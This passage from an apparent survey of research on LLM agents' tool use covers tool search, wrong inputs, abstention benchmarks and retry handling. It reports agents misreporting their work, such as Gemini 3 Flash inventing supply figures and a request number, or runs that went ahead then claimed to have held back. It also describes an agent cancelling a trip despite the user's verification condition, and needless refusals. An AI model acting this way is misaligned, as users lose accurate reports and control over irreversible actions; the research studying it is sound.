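So with about 15 tools to choose from, the best models seldom fail because they picked the wrong one. Across all 20 models, 63.3 per cent of failures had causes other than the calls themselves, such as misunderstanding the task, stopping too early or combining the results wrongly. However, the diagnosis has no category for a well-formed call with a wrong value, so such errors must have been counted in other categories.

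### Searching a large catalogue

Selection is much harder when there are too many tools to list in the context. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) simulates a retail business with 1,665 tools and 327 tasks. The agent starts with no tools and has to search for them. It can describe the information it has, the information it wants, or both, and each search returns up to 30 tools. The shortest solution to each task takes five to nine calls, most of which fetch something that a later call needs. Some tools are decoys that resemble useful ones but are described as unreliable.

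Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.1 per cent of the tasks, GPT-5.4 51.9 per cent and Llama-3.3-70B 19.0 per cent. GPT-5.4-Mini solved only 3.1 per cent, and more than half of its calls were invalid. Malformed calls were a minor problem for the larger models, making up 0.7 per cent of calls for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.4.

To find out where the failed runs went wrong, the researchers marked each valid call as useful if it produced a new value that some route to the answer required, and as useless otherwise. In 72.4 per cent of GPT-5.4's failures, the agent made at least one useful call, then a useless one, and never made progress again. Across the four models analysed, the agent had already found a tool that would have moved the task forward in 78.0 per cent of the cases where it made a useless call, so failed searches do not explain most of these calls.

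This is partly because agents favour the tools they found most recently. About three quarters of the useless calls went to tools from recent searches, while the useful tool had often turned up more than two searches earlier. Forgetting can't fully explain the problem, though, since in 42.5 per cent of cases a useful tool came up again after the agent had gone wrong, and the agent still often failed to use it.

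The direction of the search also seems to matter. An agent that needs the status of a refund can search forwards, looking for tools that accept an order number, or backwards, starting from tools that return a refund status. Models that searched backwards more often tended to solve more tasks, with a correlation of 0.80. Llama-3.1-8B, which solved none, searched forwards over 16 times as often as backwards. With only ten models, the correlation may simply mean that better models both search backwards more often and solve more tasks.

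Agents rarely called tools that sounded like the one they needed but did a different job. In some runs the researchers replaced tools that the agent needed, so that a search for `get_refund_status` might return `get_order_status`. When they mixed such near misses with broken tools, the near misses made up at most 3 per cent of the replacements that any model called, and GPT-5.4 never called one. Current models evidently read descriptions well enough to reject a tool that is described as doing something else. Descriptions don't help when a tool doesn't work as described, and replacements that silently returned wrong values reduced accuracy the most.

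Finding another route was the greater difficulty. When the replacements left only the longest solution open, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to 11.4 per cent.

### Inputs that come from earlier results

A call often needs a value from an earlier result, and it's easy to pass the wrong one. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of when agents should hold back, describes several such errors. In one task, the agent had to look up some ZIP codes and then find the distance between the places. The distance tool required a different identifier, a `place_id`, but GPT-4o gave it the ZIP codes.

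In another case, a traveller wanted to cancel a reservation and gave the booking reference IFOYYZ. The verification tool required the internal identifier `res_ifoyyz_001`, which the agent could have looked up. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 entered the booking reference instead, received the error "Traveler not found" and gave up. Ten other models got it right.

Both values are text, so a schema that asks only for text accepts either. If the schema also required the identifier to begin with `res_`, the mistake would produce a malformed call, which software can reject with a message about where to find the right value. This rule wouldn't help when the right and wrong values have the same form, as with the item numbers of the lamp and the bulbs.

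Agents also guess values they could have looked up. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, studied this sort of behaviour by reading trajectories instead of counting scores. The study covers three models, Granite 4 Small, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1, in ten scenarios involving files, spreadsheets and databases. Roig took 30 runs at random for each model and scenario, 900 in all, and read them without fixed categories, noting each pattern as it appeared and then checking for it in the other models' runs. Four patterns recurred:

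- The agent acts before it has looked, for instance by guessing how a database is organised instead of inspecting it.
- When something the task mentions is missing, the agent substitutes a plausible alternative, which Roig calls over-helpfulness.
- Irrelevant data in the context leads the agent's reasoning astray.
- Under heavier loads the agent writes malformed calls, gets caught in loops or recovers from errors inconsistently.

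The database scenarios offer many opportunities for the first two. In the hardest scenario, the agent has to combine three of six tables, and the task doesn't indicate which three. A query that names a guessed column will usually fail with an error, but a query for a substitute entity runs normally and returns real data about the wrong entity.

In the refund case, suppose the customer had mistyped her order number as 4471, which doesn't exist. An over-helpful agent finds order 4417, for a lamp, in her account and refunds that. This may well be the right order, but if she has bought two lamps, the agent may refund the wrong one, and the payments API will report the refund as completed either way. The agent could have asked her whether she meant 4417. Roig's method reveals such habits well, but it gives little evidence of how common they are in other models or tasks.

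### When the right tool is missing

Liu, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark to measure whether agents stop when they should. It consists of 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The two tasks in a pair are identical except for one change that makes it wrong to go ahead. For example, the altered task might leave out a detail the agent needs, or a required tool might be missing. To pass the pair, the agent must do the original task and, on the altered one, explicitly refuse or ask for clarification. If the altered task calls for an action that changes something, such as sending an email, the agent must also not have taken it.

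This design prevents a model from scoring well just by tending to act or tending to refuse. An agent that always acts or always refuses passes no pairs. One that refuses at random with probability *p* passes a pair with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25 per cent.

The 17 models passed between 33.0 per cent of the pairs (GPT-4o) and 59.5 per cent (Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.7 practically level). On average they passed 80.6 per cent of the sound tasks but only 59.1 per cent of the altered ones. Their behaviour in the altered tasks divides up as follows:

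| What the agent did | Share of runs (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Held back and said so | 59.9 |
| Went ahead | 19.7 |
| Took no critical action, but didn't refuse or ask | 17.8 |
| Went ahead, then claimed to have held back | 2.6 |

Of the eight kinds of change in the benchmark, models coped best with a tool set that couldn't do the job, passing 67 per cent of those pairs on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro held back when the tool was missing in every pair where they completed the sound task. GPT-4o passed only 38.0 per cent of these pairs.

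Some of the failures were silent substitutions, in which the agent uses a different tool or source from the required one without saying so. In one task, the agent had to read a student's application on a university's financial-aid portal, but the tool for reading applications was gone. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash called other tools and reported conclusions as if they had read the application. Gemini 3 Flash wrote that it had reviewed the application details and found no sign of a payment schedule. The tool it had used only checks whether exemption data are consistent, so it couldn't have shown that. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the two Claude models above all declined to substitute.

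Gemini 3 Flash went further in a disaster-relief task that required it to check that supplies were available before requesting them. The tool for checking was missing. The model made no tool calls, but it reported stocks of 1,200 bottles of water and 450 medical kits and gave a reference number for a request it had never submitted.

It isn't enough for an agent to admit that a tool is missing. In a task that required a word-counting tool, the agent told the user that it had no such tool and then carried out the later steps anyway. The user at least had a chance to notice the problem, which they wouldn't have had if the agent had silently used a substitute.

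### When a substitute is good judgement

An agent that stopped whenever its first choice of tool was unavailable would be of little use, so the benchmark requires it to stop only when there is no safe workaround. For example, if the tool for forwarding emails is broken, but the agent can read the original message and send its text in a new email, Liu, Zhang and colleagues expect it to do so.

Whether a substitute is good enough depends on what the result is for. Suppose the carrier's tracking page is down and the refund agent has only the shop's estimate of the delivery date. The estimate is enough for the order placed on 5 November, because the exact date doesn't affect the refund. If the customer had ordered in early October, an error of a few days in the estimate could put her on the wrong side of the limit. In either case, the agent shouldn't tell her that the carrier has confirmed the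 date.

A substitute for a check is harder to judge when the check is compulsory. In one task, the user told the agent not to cancel a trip unless "traveler verification succeeds", and the verification tool always returned a server error. GPT-5 tried the tool four times and GPT-5.2 twice, and both then refused to cancel. GPT-5.5 tried five times and cancelled anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 never called the tool. It read the user's account, decided that the traveller was who they claimed to be, and cancelled.

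Judging by its name, `verify_travel_and_pricing` probably checked more than the traveller's identity, so Opus's account check may not have fully replaced it, even if the purpose was to establish identity. An agent that has only a tool's description can't be sure it has reproduced everything the tool does. The user had also made the cancellation conditional on this tool's check, and a cancelled trip may be impossible to restore. Opus could have offered the account check as an alternative and let the user decide.

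Agents can also be too quick to conclude that no tool will work. Every task in *PlanBench-XL* has a solution, and the prompt states this, yet 77.3 per cent of GPT-5.4's failures, excluding formatting errors, ended with the model declaring that it could not find the answer. Llama-3.3-70B instead gave a wrong value in 81.7 per cent of its failures, either made up or taken from a tool that didn't answer the question. Giving up is safer for the user than returning a wrong value, but it can be as much a mistake as choosing the wrong tool.

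### Asking the user, and other remedies

A question to the user is often the cheapest way to get a missing value. It works for things the user knows, such as which of two lamps is broken, and does nothing for a server that is down. Agents frequently skip it. In one task from Liu, Zhang and colleagues, the request read "Find the email from about Noah Patel's birth details", with the sender's name plainly missing and several emails that might fit. Gemini 3 Flash picked one and forwarded it. Unnecessary questions are a fault too. Opus asked one user for an account number that the task didn't require, although the order number was already there. (The benchmark ends at the question, so it doesn't test whether agents make good use of the answer.)

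The researchers also tried telling agents to be more careful. A mild instruction said that the agent may ask or decline if it can't complete the request correctly or an important detail is unclear. A strong one listed checks to make before acting and forbade the agent to proceed if any of them failed. In the table, all figures but the last column are in per cent, and "needless" counts the sound tasks on which the agent refused or asked:

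| Model | Added instruction | Sound tasks passed | Altered tasks passed | Pairs passed | Needless | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 91.7 | 44.0 | 40.1 | 5.4 | 1.49 |
| | Mild | 86.8 | 65.5 | 55.6 | 9.9 | 1.72 |
| | Strong | 84.7 | 75.1 | 62.9 | 11.5 | 1.90 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | None | 86.9 | 43.0 | 36.9 | 7.6 | 1.32 |
| | Mild | 80.5 | 58.4 | 47.8 | 14.5 | 1.35 |
| | Strong | 87.6 | 67.0 | 58.2 | 9.5 | 1.80 |
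| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 76.1 | 79.0 | 59.1 | 18.8 | 1.73 |
| | Mild | 65.9 | 87.7 | 55.5 | 29.1 | 1.79 |
| | Strong | 56.4 | 92.9 | 51.2 | 40.7 | 1.77 |

The last column separates discernment from caution. If *h* is the share of altered tasks on which the model refuses or asks, and *f* the share of sound tasks on which it does the same, then

$$d' = z(h) - z(f)$$

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A model that merely becomes more cautious raises both *h* and *f*, and *d′* hardly moves. That is what happened to Opus, which was already cautious and became worse overall. The two bolder models improved a great deal, and under the strong instruction they also became better at telling the tasks apart. Some of this gain may not carry over to other settings, since the researchers wrote the strong instruction with the benchmark's eight kinds of problem in mind.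 It also forbids the agent ever to replace a required tool with another, which is safer for compulsory checks but could discourage sensible workarounds.

Making agents search longer helps less. In the runs with replaced tools, Liu, Lin and colleagues told the agent to keep exploring whenever it was about to finish with a wrong answer, up to five times per task. Most models gained less than 5 percentage points, even though the prompt revealed that the answer was wrong.

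Better descriptions seem more promising, judging by Paturi and colleagues' test of a one-sentence note on a tool's scope, although their questions required no tool. Shortening the list of tools is another option, but its effect on these benchmarks is unknown. Bandi and colleagues leave the comparison with and without distractors to future work. In *PlanBench-XL*, agents saw at most 30 tools per search and still passed over useful ones they had found, which suggests that a shorter list would have to be well chosen.

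Developers can avoid relying on the agent's judgement for compulsory checks. If the cancellation tool runs only after the system has recorded a successful verification, the agent cannot cancel the trip by ignoring the error or reading the user's account.

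## Repeating a call that has failed

Suppose the customer has agreed to her refund and the agent calls `issue_refund`, but the payments API returns an error. The agent can send the same call again, change the inputs, look for another way, or tell the customer that the refund hasn't gone through. The right response depends on the error. Agents have a reputation for repeating failed calls, and developers commonly cap the number of steps to limit this. Many agents also make the opposite mistake and give up on a call that would have worked the second time.

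### What counts as repetition

An agent can repeat itself in three ways:

- *Identical call*: it calls the same tool with the same inputs, such as `issue_refund` with the same order, item, amount and card.
- *Same tool, new inputs*: it calls `issue_refund` again but corrects the amount.
- *Repeated pattern*: it goes through the same or a similar series of calls, such as editing a file, running a test and editing the file again, without getting any further.

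Repeating an identical call is pointless only when nothing that affects the result has changed. An agent that reruns the same test after fixing a program may get a different result. A repeated request to an overloaded server may succeed if the load has dropped.

Published repeat rates are hard to compare because researchers count repeats differently. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026) counts an identical call only if it directly follows the original. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) counts an identical call anywhere in the run, whether or not the original failed. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) counts a failed call that exactly matches an earlier failed one, then counts again after sorting the inputs, so that calls differing only in input order also match.

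### Which errors call for a retry

Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, sort errors by the response they require. In the refund case, the kinds might look like this:

| Kind of error | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | The orders database is briefly overloaded when the agent calls `get_order` | Repeat the same call |
| Fixable | `issue_refund` rejects the amount "about 38 euros" and asks for a number | Call again with the corrected input |
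| Unrecoverable | The payments API refuses because the agent has no permission to issue refunds | Stop and tell the customer |
| Ambiguous | `get_order` finds no order with that number | Depends on the context |

To see whether models make these distinctions, they wrote 60 scenarios with tools that only look things up, such as flight times or parcels. Each scenario came with a transient, a fixable and an unrecoverable error, and they recorded the model's next action. Six open models received the error in an ordinary tool result and responded correctly in the following percentages of cases:

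| Model | Transient | Fixable | Unrecoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37 | 48 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 2 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98 | 98 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12 | 80 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30 | 13 | 100 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33 | 38 | 100 |

Five of the six models retried too little, while the sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, nearly always called again. Qwen3-8B scored perfectly on unrecoverable errors only because it stopped after nearly every error of any kind. Two larger models, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B, repeated the call after only 42 and 32 per cent of transient errors, so retrying too little isn't confined to the smallest models. If the database were busy for a second, an agent like these would often tell the customer that it can't find her order.

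### Why small models repeat failed calls

After a failure, the harness adds the call and the error message to the context, on the assumption that the model will learn from them. Gumaan tested this assumption by comparing the probability that the model writes a given call before and after the harness records its failure. The difference is the *corrective gain*:

$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C \oplus (a, o))$$

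Here *a* is the failed call, *o* the error message, *C* the context before the attempt, and π(*a* | *C*) the probability that the model writes *a* in that context. The symbol ⊕ means the harness appends the call and its error to the context. The record of the failure makes a repeat less likely, as intended, if *G* is positive, and more likely if *G* is negative.

Gumaan measured *G* for six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters in a simulated office with twelve tools. The failing calls were correct calls with one fault added, such as a missing input or a date in the wrong format, so all the models faced the same mistakes. *G* was negative for every model, averaging −17.38 nats per call (a nat is the unit of the natural logarithm), or −1.03 per token. Recording the failure therefore made each token of the failed call about 2.8 times as probable on average (*e*^1.03 ≈ 2.8), and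 a whole call of around 17 tokens roughly 35 million times as probable.

That number is less striking than it seems, because any exact string of 17 tokens starts with a tiny probability. Gumaan also compared the probabilities of four candidates for the next call, which were the failed call, the correct one and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. When the model always chose the most probable token, it never wrote the failed call before the failure but reproduced it exactly in 19 per cent of cases afterwards. The smallest model reproduced it in 43 per cent of cases, and two of the six models never did.

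The record of a failure contains both the text of the call and the news that it didn't work. To separate their effects, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral message that acknowledged the call without saying how it had gone. This divides the change into a copying term and a meaning term:

$$-G = \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi(a \mid C \oplus (a, o_{\text{neutral}}))}{\pi(a \mid C)}}_{\text{copying}} + \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi(a \mid C \oplus (a, o))}{\pi(a \mid C \oplus (a, o_{\text{neutral}}))}}_{\text{meaning}}$$

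On average the copying term was 14.5 nats and the meaning term 2.8, so 83 per cent of the effect came from having the text of the call in the context. The meaning term was slightly positive, perhaps because the error message repeated the tool's name and the faulty input. It would have been large and negative if the error had steered the models away from repeating the call. In a second test, on repairing Python programs, the interpreter's error messages pushed the models slightly away from the faulty program, but the copying effect was far stronger.

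The failed call's log-probability rose by about 13 nats more than that of the correct call, which rose by only 4.3 nats. Some rise in the correct call would be expected if copying makes everything similar to the context more likely, because the correct call usually shares most of its words with the failed one.

Changing the wording of the error message made little difference. Even naming the correct input didn't measurably reduce repetition. Quoting the failed call in the message, as many programs do, made a repeat somewhat more likely. A second identical failure raised the likelihood of a repeat by a further 3.3 nats, so a loop becomes harder to leave with each turn.

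### Four remedies, and why deletion did worst

Gumaan tried four changes to the harness:

- *Instruct*: the system message forbids the model to repeat a failed call.
- *Describe*: a short description of what went wrong replaces the text of the failed call.
- *Block*: the harness prevents the model from writing the exact text of a call that has failed. It intervenes only at the last token, so the model can still write a corrected call that starts the same way.
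- *Delete*: the harness removes the failed call and its error, and the model tries again.

A single model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, then attempted 24 office tasks under each arrangement, with up to six steps per task. It always chose the most probable token. The results are in per cent:

| Harness | Tasks solved | Failed actions that repeated an earlier failure exactly | Runs ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
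| Standard | 42 | 31 | 29 |
| Instruct | 58 | 24 | 17 |
| Describe | 33 | 16 | 8 |
| Block | 42 | 8 | 12 |
| Describe and block | 33 | 7 | 4 |
| Delete | 33 | 80 | 67 |

Deleting a failed call removes text that may lead the model to repeat it, but also restores the exact context in which the model made the mistake. A model that always takes the most probable token will then make the same mistake again. Some randomness in the sampling would help, though the faulty call would remain a likely choice. The harness needs to remove the failed call and also change the context in some other way.

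Replacing the failed call with a description takes its text away, and in the probability measurements this removed 76 per cent of the effect. A bare note that an attempt had failed, with no diagnosis, worked at least as well, which confirms that the benefit comes from removing the text. But the model still needs the diagnosis to write a better call, and a description may leave out the value that was wrong.

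Blocking stopped the model from repeating failed calls, but it still didn't understand why they had failed. In one task, the model tried to write a file with the input `content=str(54.6806)`, which the harness couldn't parse. Without the block, it sent this call five times. With the block, it kept the faulty input and added pieces of the error message as an extra input.

The instruction left the probability of a repeat unchanged, and the fall from 31 to 24 per cent in the free runs is within the margin of error. Yet the model solved 14 tasks instead of 10, and Gumaan does not explain why. None of the remedies that clearly reduced repetition helped the model solve more tasks. Other faults also keep a model this small from succeeding. In 18 per cent of its actions, it wrote prose instead of a call, for instance announcing that it had cancelled a meeting.

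### Larger models

In each family Gumaan tested, the effect was weaker in the larger model. A line fitted to the six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out a single model puts that point between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan advises against relying on it.

Woo and colleagues have since measured the corrective gain on models of 3 to 70 billion parameters and found the opposite sign. The average was +0.45 nats per token for their smaller models and +0.52 for their larger ones, so after a failure each token of the failed call was about 0.6 times as probable as before. The record of the failure still made a repeat more likely in about 12 per cent of cases. Copying therefore explains the behaviour of very small models well, but that of models in this range only in a minority of cases. The positive gain is also consistent with the tendency of most of these models not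 to retry after transient errors.

Some larger models nevertheless repeat themselves a great deal. Otani and colleagues had agents answer questions by calling tools that search databases or Wikipedia. One version of the agent chose each call after seeing the previous result. The other wrote a complete plan first and revised it only when a call failed. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the agent made at least one identical call, for a set of database questions (GraphQ) and a set that requires combining facts from Wikipedia (HotpotQA):

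| Model | GraphQ, step by step | GraphQ, full plan | HotpotQA, step by step | HotpotQA, full plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 35.8 | 0.0 | 45.5 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.1 | 0.3 | 39.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

When the researchers made the Wikipedia search less reliable, Gemini-3-Flash's rate rose to 66.9 per cent when it worked step by step and 13.9 per cent when it worked from a full plan. In one step-by-step run, it needed to know whether the director John Schlesinger was also a writer and producer. Its first search returned an error, as did a rephrased version and then a shortened one, and it sent the shortened one again. Its reasoning before each search reads as if it had just started the task. The planning version also hit several errors, but it kept rewording its searches and moved on to the other director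 in between.

Otani and colleagues suggest that an agent that has to plan the whole remaining route is more likely to reconsider its approach than one that only has to produce the next call. Their experiment doesn't test this explanation, but the scores do show that looping can reduce accuracy. On GraphQ, Gemini-3-Flash answered 57.7 per cent of questions correctly step by step and 74.9 per cent with a full plan. The other three models each scored about the same with either method.

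Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SciAgentGym*, looked at what agents do immediately after an error. Their environment has 1,780 scientific tools, and the benchmark built on it has 259 tasks in physics, chemistry, biology and materials science. From 6,617 errors they calculated four rates, of which these are the medians across models:

| Measure | What it counts | Median (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
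| Adaptation | Errors after which the agent changed its action at all | 32.9 |
| Tuning | Retries of the same tool with new inputs that succeeded | 6.6 |
| Switching | Changes to another tool or approach that succeeded | 15.3 |
| Loop escape | Errors after which the agent did not repeat the identical action and fail again | 35.7 |

At a loop-escape rate of 35.7 per cent, the typical model repeated the same action and failed the same way after almost two errors in three. By definition, loop escape equals adaptation plus the share of errors after which an identical repeat succeeded. The median rates of loop escape and adaptation differ by only about 3 percentage points, so repeating an action almost never worked, as one would expect if most of the errors were missing or malformed inputs rather than busy servers. Changing the inputs seldom worked either, which suggests that the agents often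 failed to understand what was wrong.

The models in this test belong to the generation of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 and are more than a year old, but even they differed widely. GPT-5 made 3.4 calls per task and solved 41.3 per cent of tasks, while Qwen3-VL-8B made 16.6 calls and solved 23.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's chance of following an error with a correct action fell to 9 per cent around the eighth and ninth steps, but rose to 63 per cent from the tenth to the twelfth. Qwen3-VL-8B's chance fell from 29 to 10 per cent over a run and stayed low.

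In other settings, identical repeats are rare. Yang and colleagues ran a coding agent with two models on 30 bug-fixing tasks. Only three times in its 30 runs did DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeat the call it had just made, and each time it did something different on the next step. Qwen3-Coder-Plus never repeated a call in this way. Both models had many failures to react to, averaging 8.7 and 7.3 respectively in the runs that had any.

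Repeated patterns were much more common in the same runs. A detector that compared stretches of the agent's activity by similarity raised 36 alarms for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 19 for Qwen3-Coder-Plus, and after one alarm it usually raised another later in the run. Some of these alarms will have come from ordinary cycles of editing and testing, but a rule that catches only identical calls would have missed nearly everything the detector found. Together, these experiments suggest that the tendency to repeat depends at least as much on the particular model, the tools and how the agent plans as on the model's size.

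### Changing how the error reaches the model

Woo and colleagues kept the error the same and changed how it appeared in the conversation. They compared several arrangements:

- the ordinary tool result;
- the tool result with a sentence of guidance added, which for a transient error says that "retrying the same call is expected to succeed";
- a note, placed in the user's part of the conversation, that restates the call and the error and gives the guidance, while the original call and result disappear;
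- the same note in a new user turn, with the original call and result still in place.

Because the guidance states what to do, the scores measure whether the model follows it, not whether it can diagnose the error. The placement of the guidance still mattered a great deal. After transient errors, Qwen3-8B repeated the call 0 per cent of the time with the ordinary result, 8 per cent with guidance in the tool result and 100 per cent with the note that replaced the failed call.

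The note without the guidance also made most models retry, but they did so whether or not the error was recoverable. Qwen2.5-7B stopped after only 30 per cent of unrecoverable errors, down from 100 per cent. The new position had made the model more willing to call a tool but no better at telling the errors apart. With the guidance added, it again stopped after every unrecoverable error.

The guidance didn't help the Llama models when the failed call was missing. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95 per cent of unrecoverable errors when it received the ordinary tool result, but after only 2 per cent when the note replaced the failed call. When the call stayed and the note came in a new user turn, it stopped every time. In follow-up tests on Llama-3.1-8B, even the instruction "Do not call any tool again" had no effect in 60 attempts, but a new user message after the failed call made the model stop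 in 59 of 60. The Llama models seem to rely on having their own failed call in the context. Gumaan's advice to remove it may therefore work for tiny models but harm some large ones.

Across 13 open models, keeping the failed call and adding a new turn led to the correct next action more often than replacing the call, by 3.9 percentage points for the smaller models and 5.3 for the larger ones. Nearly all of this gain came from the two Llama models mentioned above. The choice hardly mattered for the other models, and Qwen2.5-7B did slightly worse with the new turn. On errors inserted into real coding sessions, the new turn helped one larger model (57.8 per cent against 45.6), but the test covered only six sessions.

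The researchers then built the new-turn arrangement into the software that runs the model. It has to recognise errors from their wording, since it can't see inside the tools. They tested it on ToolMaze, a benchmark that makes tools fail on purpose. With a temporary fault, a run passes only if the model calls the failed tool again and completes the required calls. With a permanent fault, it passes if the model stops at the failing tool, so a pass doesn't mean that the user got what they wanted. The pass rates, in per cent, were:

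| Models | Fault | Ordinary tool result | Note in a new turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, 7–8B | None | 61.0 | 60.0 |
| | Temporary | 2.7 | 28.3 |
| | Permanent | 48.3 | 51.0 |
| Two models, 32–70B | None | 83.0 | 86.0 |
| | Temporary | 45.0 | 55.0 |
| | Permanent | 51.0 | 62.0 |

Across the two kinds of fault, the gain was 14.2 percentage points for the smaller models and 10.5 for the larger ones. Yet the software gave the right guidance for only 29.8 per cent of the errors, the wrong guidance for 3.9 per cent, and none for the rest. When the guidance came from a program that knew the kind of every fault, the pass rate was another 17 to 19 points higher, even though that program put its guidance in the tool result, generally the weaker position. Knowing the kind of error therefore seems to matter more than how the guidance is delivered. A tool's developer usually knows the kind of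 error and could include it in the error message.

The same software made no measurable difference on Loud/Quiet, a set of 24 longer tasks with both visible and silent faults (−1.1 points for the smaller models and +0.5 for the larger ones). Correcting a single step may not change how a long task ends, and the models already scored about 80 per cent on these tasks, so they had less room to improve.

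The note's clearest benefit was getting agents to stop. In six small coding tasks, the agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access without a token. With ordinary tool results, Qwen3-8B sent an average of 7.7 requests and Qwen3-32B sent 3.8. In a third of Qwen3-8B's runs and half of Qwen3-32B's, the agent then wrote a results file with contents it can only have made up. With the note, both models made one request, reported the problem and wrote no file in any of the 12 runs. The risk is that the note repeats text from a tool in the user's part of the conversation, where the model might give more weight to a malicious instruction hidden in an error message.

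### When the failed call may have worked

Woo and colleagues wrote scenarios in which the tools only read data, so a needless retry did no harm, and they did not measure side effects in any of their tests. Their advice that a retry should succeed would be dangerous for a payment. If `issue_refund` times out, the agent knows only that no answer arrived. The payments API may never have received the request, or it may have paid the €38.50 before the connection broke. In the second case, repeating the call would bring the customer's total refund to €77.00. Suppose that three in ten timed-out refunds have gone through. Retrying at once then overpays by an average of 0.3 × €38.50 = €11.55, while looking up the refund first costs a few cents.

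Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, put a layer of software between the model and its tools to make this check. For the refund it would work as follows:

1. The layer sends the call together with an idempotency key, an identifier for this one refund.
2. If the API clearly reports success or failure, the layer passes that on.
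3. If the outcome is unclear, the layer waits and then looks up whether a refund for the lamp exists.
4. If it finds the refund, it reports success. If the check is inconclusive, it waits and checks again. Only if the check shows that there is no refund does it send the call again, with the same key.

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Reading an order is idempotent, but paying a refund normally isn't. The key makes the payment effectively idempotent, because an API that supports such keys records the ones it has processed and doesn't pay twice for the same one. Without this support, only the check can prevent a double payment, and it can fail if the first payment is still in progress when the layer runs the check.

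Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its inputs and a time window. If the agent retries an hour later and the software computes a new key, the API will treat the call as a new refund. If the shop owes the customer two separate payments of the same amount, two calls in the same window could share a key, and the customer would receive only one payment. It is safer to create the key once for each intended payment and store it.

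A record may exist but be incomplete, so for an invoice the layer checks the invoice number and amount as well as whether the entry exists. The check can also miss a change that has already happened, since a database may take a while to show it. Developers have to write a check for each action because the call alone doesn't specify what counts as done.

In a simulated test, Gemini Flash-Lite had to activate a customer's account and send one welcome message, or else record an invoice. The researchers injected timeouts, delayed updates, partial updates and conflicts at three levels of frequency. They compared the layer with an agent that had instructions to retry without checking and to leave out the keys. Each row covers 25 runs per method, in per cent:

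| Task | Faults | Success, blind retry | Success, check first | Duplicates, blind retry | Duplicates, check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 92 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| | Medium | 84 | 100 | 44 | 16 |
| | High | 64 | 100 | 72 | 20 |
| Record invoice | Low | 100 | 100 | 32 | 0 |
| | Medium | 96 | 96 | 52 | 16 |
| | High | 96 | 100 | 76 | 20 |

On the invoice task with frequent faults, the agent that retried blindly succeeded in 96 per cent of runs but duplicated an action in 76 per cent, so the success rate did not reveal the duplicates. The comparison makes the new method look better than it should, since few developers would tell an agent to retry payments blindly. Duplicates also remained in up to a fifth of the runs with the check. There should have been none if every repeat had carried the original key and every tool had honoured it.

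In a separate test on the customer task, a version that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80 per cent of runs and duplicated actions in 20 per cent. The figures were about 72 and 28 per cent for a version that checked and then retried, and 58 and 42 per cent for one that retried without checking. With so few runs, the difference between the two checking versions may be due to chance, but most of the benefit evidently came from the check. If an agent handling a refund can't establish what happened, it can leave the payment alone and pass the case to a person.

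### Loop detectors and training

A harness can also detect repetition and interrupt it. The simplest detector counts identical calls, but as the bug-fixing runs showed, it would miss most unproductive patterns. Comparing only tool names also works poorly, because a useful cycle of editing and testing looks the same as a useless one. Yang and colleagues therefore built ToolPulse, which also considers the inputs, the errors and what the agent has already done. When it detects a problem, it adds a message to the next tool result. In one case, the agent ran the same search three times in a row, received a reminder, and switched to running tests.

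In early experiments, the researchers learned not to send reminders too soon. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had corrected itself after each of its identical calls, so they raised the threshold for a reminder from two identical calls to three. They also found that failure is often part of normal work, as when a programmer runs a test to reproduce a bug. In one run without reminders, the agent found that pytest, a testing program, was missing and installed it. An agent that received reminders first tried to write its own substitute and installed pytest only after further failures.

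The main experiment covered 1,350 runs on 90 bug-fixing tasks with three models. When ToolPulse correctly identified an unproductive stretch and stepped in, the agent substantively changed its approach in 61.6 to 90.9 per cent of cases. Short reminders did best overall, ahead of detailed advice from a second model. But the agents used fewer tokens only in some settings, and they fixed about as many bugs as they did without help, which suggests that leaving a loop doesn't help an agent find the bug.

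Training on examples of recovery may help more with that. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on 11,074 trajectories in which some calls fail and the next call corrects the inputs. Its success rate on their benchmark rose from 23.4 to 30.1 per cent, and it made fewer calls. Training it only on trajectories without errors raised the rate to 26.6 per cent. Including the errors raised the score in chemistry from 26.4 to 35.2 per cent but lowered it in materials science from 14.7 to 9.1 per cent, on a set of only 37 tasks.

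## Misreading what a tool returns

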